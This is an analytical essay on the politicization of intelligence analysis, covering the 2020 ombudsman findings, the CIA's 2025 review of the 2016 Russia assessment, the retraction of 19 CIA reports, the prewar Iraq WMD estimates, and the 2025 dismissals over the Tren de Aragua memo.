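The clearest official finding of bottom-up politicization concerns China. In October 2020 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked Barry Zulauf to look into intelligence agencies' work on foreign interference in that year's presidential election. Zulauf was the agencies' analytic ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints of bias or pressure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sent the senators his findings on 6 January 2021 (ODNI 2021).

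Zulauf reported that China analysts seemed reluctant to have their work brought forward because they tended to disagree with the Trump administration's policies and, in his summary, did not want their intelligence used to support those policies. He considered this a violation of the rule that analysis must be independent of political considerations. He did not say how many analysts felt this way. Analysts working on Russia, by contrast, complained that their managers were slowing their work down or did not want to take it to policymakers who received it badly.

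Part of the gap between reporting on Russia and on China arose more innocently, because analysts covering the two countries used the words "influence" and "interference" differently. In 2017 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, had issued definitions for Russia, but nobody had written any for China. Policymakers noticed that activities they considered similar produced different amounts of reporting at different levels of confidence. As in the 1967 dispute over Vietnamese militia, people who had not agreed on what to count could easily suspect each other of dishonesty.

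Zulauf also documented pressure from above:

- Officials drew up talking points to accompany a public official's statement in March 2020. They heard analysts' concerns but did not fully address them. Nobody admitted to Zulauf that he or she had written the text.
- Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, held up a memorandum on election threats for weeks before its publication in May. Zulauf thought some of the editing looked politically motivated.
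- John Ratcliffe, Grenell's successor, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment, knowing that analysts disagreed. Ratcliffe told Zulauf that he had based his conclusions on the intelligence he saw.

In October two national intelligence officers, senior analysts on the council, wrote a memorandum giving an alternative view of China's activities. CIA managers pressed the officers' colleagues on loan from the CIA, who would eventually have to return there, to withdraw their support. The council published the memorandum anyway. Zulauf concluded there had been "politicization from above and below".

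His inquiry had gaps, since he did not interview Grenell or the staff who had left with him. No official described an edit to him in openly political terms. But he had emails, interviews, and complaints that reached him through ombudsmen in three agencies. At the senators' request, he also had specialists check the finished products from January to October against the agencies' analytic standards, and they found no evidence of politicization. The problems he described were in delays, drafts and telephone calls, which reviewers who read only the finished reports would have missed.

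Zulauf thought analysts had partly lost their objectivity in reaction to pressure. They remembered the misuse of intelligence before the Iraq war and felt they had to fight to stop it happening again. This is the loop of mutual suspicion that Rovner describes. It better explains the anger of the Russia analysts than the reluctance of the China analysts, who, Zulauf reported, objected to the policies themselves.

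Zulauf was judging his own superiors. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021), he recalls telling Ratcliffe that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe expected criticism from Congress but let the report go out unchanged.

Commentators tended to emphasize the half of the report that suited them. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* led with the China analysts. In The National Interest's *Depoliticizing Intelligence*, Pillar used the report as evidence against Grenell and Ratcliffe. He attributed to the ombudsman, Zulauf, the observation that analysis had been "delayed, distorted or obstructed", but Zulauf had presented this as a view widely shared among analysts. Zulauf himself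 confirmed a pattern of delay and several attempts at politicization.

The dispute over China continued in public. The Washington Times (2021) reported on a 7 January memorandum in which Ratcliffe said that the majority of analysts had not fully captured Beijing's efforts to influence the election. Two months later, under a new administration, ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) adopted the majority's view. It also recorded the dissent of the national intelligence officer for cyber issues, who believed China had taken some steps to undermine Trump's reelection, and referred readers to Ratcliffe's memorandum.

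AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (March 2026) carried a report of further remarks that Zulauf had recorded, including one about keeping intelligence from "that vulgarian in the Oval Office". If the quotation is accurate, it is stronger evidence of motive than the paraphrase in his published findings. On 16 July 2026 President Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered in 2020, and the White House declassified a large amount of election-related intelligence to support him. Curlee, a critic of the administration, points out that a three-page CIA note in the release had no date, authoring office or description of its sources. The China analysts may have been biased, but an unsigned note is a poor way to correct that, because outsiders cannot tell who reached the judgment or how.

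### CIA's review of the 2016 Russia assessment

In May 2025 Ratcliffe, who had become CIA director that year, ordered a review of a disputed assessment of Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 election. The agencies had completed the assessment on 30 December 2016. They judged that President Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. Ratcliffe was not neutral on the subject. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that as director of national intelligence he had released Russian allegations against Democrats while acknowledging that they might not be true. But he gave the review to the CIA's own analysts.

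The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concentrates on the last of the three judgments. Analysts had less than a week to draft the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies, work that can ordinarily take months. The head of the National Security Agency wrote at the time that his analysts were not fully comfortable with this schedule. The reviewers said the rush to publish before the change of president raised questions about a political motive, but they offered no direct evidence of one. The outgoing president also had an ordinary reason to hurry, since his authority would end on 20 January.

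Secrecy worsened the effects of the rushed schedule. The judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump depended heavily on one highly classified CIA report. John Brennan, then the agency's director, had restricted access to it since the summer, and most participants from other agencies first saw it at their only coordination meeting, on 19 December. More than 200 officials later received the most secret version of the finished assessment, so it is hard to justify such tight limits on the people checking it.

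The reviewers also criticized the agency heads for taking over the process, sidelining the National Intelligence Council, and shutting out the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. One business day before the coordination meeting, Brennan told CIA staff that he and the heads of the FBI and national intelligence had reached a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. The drafters consistently said that they had not felt pressure to reach particular conclusions. Judging by the earlier experiments on accountability, though, hearing the boss's view early could have influenced them without their noticing.

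The sharpest criticism concerned the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia by a former British intelligence officer. FBI leaders would take part only if the dossier was included. The authors and several senior CIA managers objected strongly, and the head of CIA analysis warned Brennan that including it would endanger "the credibility of the entire paper". Brennan overruled them. The agency heads put a two-page summary in an annex and stated that it had played no part in the conclusions. But the main text listed the annex as support for the judgment about Trump, which undercut that statement.

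The three judgments came out of the review in different condition:

| Judgment about Putin's aims | Main support | Confidence in 2016 | Reviewers' view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermine faith in American democracy | Several high-quality sources | High | Well documented |
| Damage Clinton | Several high-quality sources | High | Well documented |
| Help Trump win | One secret report, public behavior and inference | High at CIA and FBI; moderate at NSA | Moderate was more appropriate |

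The reviewers noted that the authors had left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. Two senior CIA officials responsible for Russia had asked Brennan to drop the judgment about Trump because they thought it was weakly supported and unnecessary. But the reviewers did not call the judgment false. They accepted the quality of the secret report, checked the raw intelligence behind it, and found that the authors' reading of an ambiguous clause fit that intelligence best. They described much of the assessment's method as robust, citing its 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, and called the whole assessment "defensible".

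CIA (2025) announced the release on 2 July as a step toward objectivity and transparency. The same day, according to The Japan Times, Ratcliffe posted that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals — all to get Trump". He did not mention the reviewers' finding, near the end of their eight pages, that the assessment was defensible. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history.

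Ratcliffe's charge had some basis, since Brennan had overridden experienced officers on the dossier. But overruling officers is different from silencing them. Their emails survive, and the assessment itself included the NSA's lower confidence. The review is better than the publicity around it. The reviewers used standards that the agencies had last updated in 2015, gave reasons for each criticism, and reported a conclusion that did not help their director. Curlee, who considers the surrounding campaign retaliation, accepts that they identified real problems. She also notes that the Senate intelligence committee had earlier endorsed the assessment with bipartisan support.

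### The nineteen reports

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA reports. CIA (2026) said they fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board behind Team B, had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, agreed with the board.

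The agency published redacted versions of three:

- a 2015 report on pressure against LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa
- a July 2020 report, from Trump's first term, on how pandemic shortages of contraceptives threatened economic development
- a 2021 report on women's role in radicalizing and recruiting white extremists

The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026) welcomed the decision and said the 2015 report had advocated LGBT academic programs at universities in the region. If so, the report broke the rule that analysts should not recommend policy. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said he had been sending such reports back for years because "they contain no intelligence", according to CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026). But a report that a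 senator finds useless is not necessarily biased.

Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review the President's Daily Brief, read the three published reports and concluded that none was an ideological tract. He argues in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that they made clear judgments, cited their reporting and drew implications without recommending policy. He and other former officials said the subjects reflected the priorities of the governments in office at the time. That is a good answer to complaints about the choice of subjects, since policymakers decide what they want to know about, but it does not settle whether the analysts also shaded their conclusions to please those governments. O'Neill worries more that analysts will learn which conclusions bring punishment and begin to hedge.

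The advisory board's independence is doubtful. The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026) reports that Trump had named its new members a year earlier, including Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, and Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* says the retracted work appears sound and suggests that the administration may want to shape its own account of threats. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals must make such judgments. Taken literally, his rule would exclude even good outside reviewers.

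A partisan board could still have found real faults, but the CIA's announcement makes this hard to check. The agency named the general standard but did not identify any sentence in the three reports that violated it. The Federalist, which puts the number of reports examined at 300, could not find out how the board had chosen them. If the board picked mainly reports on subjects that the administration disliked, it would have found mainly one kind of bias. Nineteen out of 300 is about 6 percent, but nobody can say whether the CIA's analysts were biased in one direction without knowing how many reports on other subjects would have failed the same test.

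The CIA has also made later checking harder. According to Nagaland Post's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns*, which cites the Washington Post, the agency withdrew 17 of the reports outright and recalled two for revision, and they will disappear from its databases. In 1976 an official could read Team B's report beside the estimate it attacked and judge which was more convincing, but policymakers who want to make that comparison now will have only the three redacted reports.

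## How doubts disappear between the evidence and the public case: Iraq, 2002–03

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles. The American government has since released much of the secret estimate behind these claims, so outsiders can compare it with the public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) makes the most detailed comparison. The record is especially detailed on two claims, that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium and that it made biological weapons in laboratories on trucks.

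### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy, each 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across. Strong tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. On 10 April CIA analysts reported that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

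Analysts at the Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, disagreed the next day. The tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and the analysts thought the purchase "more likely supports a different application", such as rockets. By May they had identified a matching 81-millimeter artillery rocket. Iraq had told international inspectors that it used tubes of this kind for the rocket, and in 1996 the inspectors had found more than 66,000 such tubes at an Iraqi factory.

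In July the CIA replied, wrongly, that the tubes matched a centrifuge that Gernot Zippe, a German scientist, had designed in the 1950s. Their walls were more than three times as thick as any in Zippe's designs, and they were more than twice as long. The CIA's better argument was that Iraq was asking for more precision than rockets need. But Pentagon rocket engineers told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets, and that inexperienced engineers tend to specify too much precision. Iraq was copying an Italian rocket that used tubes of the same alloy and size.

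The two sides hardly argued with each other. Over the following year the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes, but most went only to senior policymakers, and analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the CIA director, testified that he did not know about the dispute until mid-September 2002. Until then he could have given the president only his own agency's view.

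That month several Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate before Congress voted on the war. The agencies produced it in about three weeks, though such estimates normally take months. Its key judgments, the summary at the front, called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes and other equipment "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. The drafters noted in parentheses that the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for something else. For reasons other than the tubes, the department did think Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. In a separate box, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed that the program had restarted at all.

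A careful reader of the estimate could therefore find the dissents but could not tell how evenly the agencies had split. The phrase "most agencies" included two that mainly collect intelligence, one by intercepting communications and the other by taking satellite pictures. Of the four that had weighed all the evidence, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy and State Departments did not.

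### Curveball's laboratories

The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who was talking to German intelligence by 2000. He said he had worked on seven mobile plants for producing biological agents. The Germans passed more than a hundred reports to the Pentagon but were reluctant to let Americans question him. The only American intelligence official who met him before the war was a Defense Department specialist advising the CIA, who saw him once, in May 2000, and thought Curveball had a terrible hangover.

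In December 2000 the agencies wrote that the story of Iraqi mobile facilities for making biological agents came from "a single source" and was "unconfirmed", though they considered the source credible. By October 2002 they were stating as fact that "Baghdad has transportable facilities" for this purpose, citing "multiple" sources.

The other sources added little:

- An Iraqi defector had described mobile research laboratories but not production plants. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, had introduced him to the Pentagon. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that some of his information was "pure fabrication".
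- Another asylum seeker had mentioned mobile production in one report.
- Two handwritten Iraqi notes from the mid-1990s suggested that Iraq had once considered the idea.

Satellite pictures showed buildings where Curveball said they would be. Analysts treated this as confirmation of his account, although they never saw a mobile plant at any of the sites. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that without Curveball's reporting one "could only honestly say" that Iraq had a motive to build such plants and was trying to buy parts for them.

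No agency dissented from the biological section. Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the new one began by stating that Iraq had them. A CIA analyst later said the sentence should have included the words "we assess".

### From the estimate to the public case

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies finished the estimate, Tenet released an unclassified white paper based on it. Most of its key judgments matched the estimate's, but the drafters had removed many of the qualifications. For example, they cut "We judge that" from the sentence "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents". They also cut an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

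White House officials had asked for a white paper in May, months before the senators requested the estimate. The intelligence officer in charge told the committee that he had advised the drafter to avoid the word "we" because nobody had decided whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. The committee identifies him only by his post, which Pillar held from 2000 to 2005. Pillar has since said publicly that he regrets his part in the paper.

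His explanation accounts for the missing "we", but it does not explain why the 2002 paper also left out expressions of doubt. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed uncertainty with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Nor does his explanation account for why the 2002 paper, in saying that Iraq could deliver biological agents, added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland". The secret estimate had discussed such an attack only in a separate passage, as something Iraq might try if it feared for the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge.

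Officials gave a different reason for leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies, saying Iraq might learn that American experts would believe a cover story about rockets. The concern was reasonable in principle, but Iraq had already given inspectors that explanation in 1996, and the white paper itself disclosed that some specialists accepted it. The omission mainly kept readers from learning that the dissenters included the government's centrifuge experts.

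Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He had spent days at CIA headquarters checking the text, and the CIA removed some of the White House's additions because they rested on one uncorroborated source. He told the Council there was "controversy" about the tubes and mentioned the rocket explanation. But he used claims from both Curveball and the defector whose reporting the Defense Intelligence Agency had called unreliable, and assured the Council he had "solid sources".

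| Stage | Tubes: doubts included | Tubes: doubts missing | Laboratories: doubts included | Laboratories: doubts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessments, 2000–01 | Energy: "more likely supports a different application" | CIA's first report did not mention rockets | "a single source"; "unconfirmed" | Concerns of the one American who had met Curveball |
| Secret estimate, October 2002 | Energy: "probably are not part of the program"; State's dissent | The even split among the four agencies | None about the sources | "Unconfirmed"; the fabrication warning |
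| White paper, October 2002 | "some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons | Names of the dissenting agencies | None in the key judgments | "We judge" |
| Powell's speech, February 2003 | "controversy" | Names of the dissenting agencies | None | The fabrication warning; new doubts about Curveball |

The specialist who had met Curveball raised new doubts after reading a draft of Powell's speech. On 4 February he e-mailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force, warning against making Curveball the "backbone" of the case because the Germans were still trying to establish whether he "was who he said he was". The deputy chief replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that the people in charge were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about, though he thought they were owed a sentence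 or two of warning. Powell gave the speech the next day with Curveball's claims still in it. In 2004 the American agencies concluded that Curveball had made up his story.

The deputy chief had concluded for himself what his superiors wanted to know. He did not say that anyone had told him to keep quiet.

### The Pentagon's separate route

Analysts normally weigh reports before policymakers use them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, began doing some of this work itself. It set up a small team, the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, to search raw and finished intelligence for connections between terrorist groups and the states that might support them. Feith's organization also included the Office of Special Plans, whose name, according to Rovner, became shorthand for all of the policy office's prewar activities.

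An analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency found reports from the mid-1990s that she thought the intelligence agencies had overlooked. She complained that the CIA had gathered extensive evidence of a relationship between Iraq and al-Qaida but had not stated the conclusion. Reexamining neglected reports was legitimate. But Pentagon officials presented their own findings to the CIA on 15 August 2002, and also briefed the White House. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work was lawful but inappropriate, because the officials had given policymakers an alternative intelligence assessment without making clear that they disagreed with the agencies.

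Searching raw reports for one kind of connection can produce a long list of supporting reports even if the connection is not real. If 5 percent of reports wrongly suggest cooperation between two parties, a search will find 10 such reports in 200 and 100 in 2,000. The proportion is the same, but a policymaker who sees only the list will think there is ten times as much evidence. A CIA analyst would ask how many reports were searched and what the others contained, while someone preparing a public case has little reason to.

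Pillar separates the supposed alliance between Iraq and al-Qaida from the claims about weapons. He calls the alliance a "manufactured issue" that the administration built by selecting scraps of reporting and repeatedly asking the agencies to look for links. Many people, including opponents of the war, believed Iraq had banned weapons. He also thinks that analysts who had used up their energy and credibility resisting the claims about al-Qaida had less appetite for a second fight over weapons.

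The CIA's own work on al-Qaida complicates this contrast. In June 2002 its head of analysis asked for a speculative paper that would "stretch to the maximum the evidence you had". The paper stated at the start that its approach was "purposefully aggressive" and that there were critical gaps in knowledge. The agency's regional analysts still objected, and someone complained to the ombudsman within days. Even this paper found "no conclusive evidence of cooperation on specific terrorist operations".

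In 2008 the Senate committee published a second report, comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence available to them. It found that the estimates generally supported officials' statements about Iraq's weapons, though officials had often left out the disagreements. It found no such support for their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners. This fits Pillar's distinction well, because officials mostly repeated the agencies' bad conclusions about weapons with fewer doubts, but went beyond what the agencies had concluded about al-Qaida.

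### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, a week before the American estimate. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which brings together intelligence chiefs and senior officials from the policy ministries, was responsible for the text. In March it had described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In his foreword to the dossier, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

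The dossier also said that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that the claim was thought to concern battlefield munitions. Several British newspapers took it to mean that missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus. Shortly before publication, Blair's chief of staff objected to a sentence saying that Saddam would use these weapons if he believed his regime was in danger. He said it supported the argument that attacking Iraq would create the threat. The JIC's chairman removed that condition.

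The American white paper had a similar gap. It left out the secret estimate's section on when Iraq might use its weapons. Its drafters said the section was outside their assignment and the agencies had little confidence in those judgments. Two Democratic senators, Bob Graham and Carl Levin, got parts of it released on 7 October, including the judgment that Saddam was unlikely to sponsor an attack on the United States unless it invaded. According to Rovner, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, then telephoned Tenet, who told a reporter that the agencies and the president did not disagree. Tenet later regretted the statement because it made him look like "a partisan player".

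The British, however, were more careful than the Americans about the tubes. Their dossier said there was "no definitive intelligence" that the tubes were for a nuclear program. British analysts had noticed that Iraq wanted the tubes to have a coating that would react badly with uranium gas, so the coating would have to be stripped off before enrichment.

Rovner uses Britain and the United States to test the theory that closeness to policymakers causes politicization. British ministries help write JIC assessments, which contain no dissenting footnotes, while American agencies work at a greater distance from policymakers and argue openly. He finds that both governments pressed their agencies despite this difference. The treatment of the aluminum tubes also fits the theory poorly, since the closer British system kept a doubt that the Americans had reduced to "some believe".

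### What the inquiries looked for

The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments on Iraq's weapons, or that Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA had pressured them. Its staff had interviewed more than 200 people and followed up with five people who were said to know of pressure. One analyst said a senior official had berated him over Cuba, not Iraq. Others described Cheney's visits as fact-finding.

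The committee mainly tested whether anyone would report being pressured. Richard Kerr, a former CIA official who had reviewed the agency's work on Iraq, told the staff that some people had complained to his team about repeated questioning. He and his colleagues would not name them and did not think anyone had changed a judgment because of it. Tenet refused to hand over earlier drafts of the estimate's biological section. Those drafts might have shown who removed the doubts and when, as the surviving drafts of the 1963 Vietnam estimate do.

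The committee's members disagreed about what the interviews proved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, the senior Democrat, John Rockefeller, said the report failed to convey an "environment of intense pressure", since officials had already stated their conclusions in public. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, answered that there was no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst. Both could be right, because analysts could have known what their superiors wanted without anyone demanding it of them.

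The later inquiries had different assignments. President Bush's Robb–Silberman commission (2005) examined why the agencies had been wrong, but had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. It found that political pressure had not caused analysts to change their judgments, but that they had worked in a climate that discouraged skepticism.

In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review of the quality and use of the intelligence found no deliberate distortion, but considered it a serious weakness that the dossier omitted the JIC's warnings about how thin the evidence was. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 inquiry into the decision to go to war found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that the JIC should have corrected the words "beyond doubt". Lord Hutton,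 a senior judge, came closest to finding that the JIC had anticipated what Blair wanted. In his 2004 inquiry into the death of a government weapons expert, he wrote that Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have subconsciously influenced the JIC's members.

Most of these inquiries found that readers received a more certain account than the evidence justified, but none found that a leader had ordered analysts to reach a false conclusion.

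### Sincere error and growing certainty

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures and advised the CIA, thought the error was largely sincere. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden earlier programs and was still obstructing inspectors, so it was reasonable to think he had something to hide. Governments that opposed the war believed much the same. Jervis noted that the administration pressed the agencies hardest about Iraq's alleged ties to al-Qaida, and there they mostly resisted. He accepted that the political climate probably made analysts too certain, but thought better analysis would have made the estimate more cautious without reversing its conclusion.

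The order of events supports him, because both mistakes came too early for later pressure to have caused them. The CIA decided what the tubes were for in April 2001, before the September attacks and the public campaign for war. The agencies accepted Curveball as credible in December 2000, while Bill Clinton was still president.

Rovner puts more weight on what happened in 2002. He thinks the administration largely ignored intelligence it disliked until the summer, then began hinting at the answers it wanted as it committed itself to removing Saddam, and turned to direct pressure in the autumn, when members of Congress began asking for better evidence. His clearest examples of direct pressure are Rice's call to Tenet and a White House meeting on 21 December, at which the president asked for a more persuasive presentation. Both concerned how to present the case and came after the agencies had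 finished the estimate, so they help explain Tenet's public support but not the estimate's mistakes.

The evidence for indirect pressure is in the wording of the intelligence assessments. In March 2002 the CIA wrote that Iraq "may be trying" to restart its enrichment program. By August it said Iraq's purchases showed that it "has begun" to do so, although Rovner says the agency had gathered no new evidence that the aluminum tubes were for enrichment. The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile rose from at most 100 tons to between 100 and 500, partly because satellite pictures seemed to show decontamination trucks near suspected weapons sites. A State Department analyst pointed out that these could be fire trucks, which are also needed at sites storing ordinary munitions.

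The change in wording fits Rovner's account, but it also fits a simpler one in which analysts who already believed in the weapons read each new report as further proof. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence, and the available evidence supports no stronger conclusion. Pillar is more confident, and thinks awareness of what policymakers wanted was "almost certainly" one reason analysts did not look harder for innocent explanations of Saddam's behavior. As the officer responsible for the region at the time, he knew the process unusually well, but he also had an interest in how people explain its failure.

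The estimate's errors and the analysts' denials are not enough to settle whether Pillar is right. Honest analysts could have made most of the errors. When committee staff asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them, an analyst who had quietly adjusted to a superior's known wishes could truthfully have said no.

Analysts' response to new evidence is a better test. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and could visit sites that the agencies had seen only from above. In March 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. American intelligence managers did not reopen their main judgments. Rovner attributes this to politicization, because Tenet had publicly backed the president and his subordinates thought war was inevitable.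 Jervis's account would attribute more of it to the ordinary difficulty of giving up a firm belief. The deputy chief's reply about Curveball supports Rovner's explanation in at least one office.

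## Dismissals, security clearances and control of the agencies

In 2025 the second Trump administration began dismissing intelligence officials and revoking security clearances, saying it was ending the political misuse of intelligence. Curlee calls this retaliation and treats it as a separate type of politicization, one that targets the whole workforce as well as altering individual estimates. Both sides expect punishing one official to change how others work, but they disagree about which conduct the administration is punishing.

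### How one dismissal affects other analysts

Laird's demand in 1969 concerned one paragraph, and few people outside the drafting group needed to know about it. News of a public dismissal reaches everyone in the agencies, including analysts who cover another country and never met the person, and they have to guess what the person did wrong. If the leader names a fault, such as ignoring a reliable source, analysts can avoid that fault and otherwise work as before. If the leader says only that the person opposed the president, analysts cannot tell which sentence caused the trouble, and any unwelcome conclusion may look dangerous, whatever the subject.

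Dismissals can have this effect even if they are rare. The invented analyst described earlier gained 10 points for a correct report that was later checked against events, lost 1 point for an unwelcome one, and did better by being honest only if the chance of a check was above 1/6. Suppose the lost point represents a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a career worth 1,000 points. If a colleague's dismissal makes the analyst put that chance at 1 in 200, the expected loss rises to 5 points, and honesty is the better choice only if the chance of a check is above 5/6. At 1 in 150, honesty is the worse choice even if a check is certain, although the analyst still thinks dismissal very unlikely and nobody has mentioned the analyst's own paper.

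Leaders can also punish people for past work. Analysts then have to consider what a future administration might dislike, and they are safest writing papers too vague to offend anyone.

The same process could improve analysis. If some analysts had slanted their work against a president, and their agency could show where, removing them would discourage others from doing the same. The effect depends largely on whether the leader can point to a real fault.

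### The Tren de Aragua memo

Tren de Aragua is a gang that formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and spread abroad with Venezuelan migrants. In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, President Trump's homeland security adviser, wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang to invade the United States. Curlee, then an acting senior director on the National Security Council staff, says she passed the question to the National Intelligence Council. By her account, its wording was almost identical to the condition in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the president remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. The question was not improper in itself, since a government lawyer would have good reason to ask whether the facts met a legal condition. But the council could also tell from it which answer the White House could use.

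The council completed its assessment on 26 February and found that Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the Act anyway and stated in his proclamation that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". The New York Times revealed the assessment on 20 March, and the Justice Department opened a leak investigation the next day.

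On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, e-mailed several officials, including the council's acting chair, Michael Collins. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported his messages in the New York Times, relying on people briefed on them. The first message is slightly better supported, because one person read it to Reuters and a second confirmed it, according to NDTV's *Why an email by US intel chief Tulsi Gabbard's aide*. Kent attached the newspaper article, asked for a "rethink" and wanted a new assessment by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that sending gang members to America was a hostile act "even if the gov of Venezuela isn't specifically tasking or enabling" their operations. On 3 April he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard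 or the president.

Policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a judgment. *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that Kent may have wanted to take account of new interviews with detained migrants. His defenders said he was trying to show more of what the agencies knew. His e-mail of 24 March gives them little support, because in it he challenged the judgment itself, asking how any agency had concluded that Venezuela's government was not orchestrating the gang's actions in the United States. His request on 3 April for a change of emphasis fits their account better. He wanted the text to say first that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and then to explain what the agencies knew about their ties to the government. But that day he also wanted to keep the document from being used against Gabbard or Trump,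 a political reason for the changes that is much harder to defend. Gabbard's office called the New York Times story "false and fabricated", according to a Reuters report that CSIS cites.

In the second memo, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, analysts again judged that Maduro's government was not directing the gang's operations in the United States and "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with it. They noted that the gang worked in loose local cells and that Venezuelan forces had driven it from its prison base in 2023, although its leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials. The intelligence agencies also had not found the messages and payments they would expect if the government were directing the gang.

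FBI analysts agreed with the main judgment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them to destabilize other countries. The analysts relied on interviews with detained migrants. Most other agencies did not find these migrants credible because they had reasons to offer incriminating stories. The Miami Herald describes a separate FBI report that contradicts the council's assessment. The agencies disagreed in good faith about part of the evidence, and the council included the FBI's dissent.

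Curlee says Collins "held firm" and lost his career for it, but Savage and colleagues describe him as more accommodating. They report that he agreed to prepare a new assessment and accepted some of Kent's edits, but kept the central judgment. The new assessment still contradicted Trump's proclamation. Kent was reportedly happy with it and ordered it declassified, and the government released it on 5 May in response to a public records request. On 13 May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

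Gabbard's office told the Associated Press that the two had lost their jobs for opposing Trump, but gave no examples. Officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda, according to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025). The whistleblowers remain unnamed, and their charge, as officials described it, could apply to accurate analysis as well as biased analysis, because a correct judgment can also undermine a president's agenda.

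Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, analysts "can only conclude" that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Gabbard's office described the two fired officials as the president's opponents, which made it harder to believe that she just wanted her own people in senior posts, as new administrations often do.

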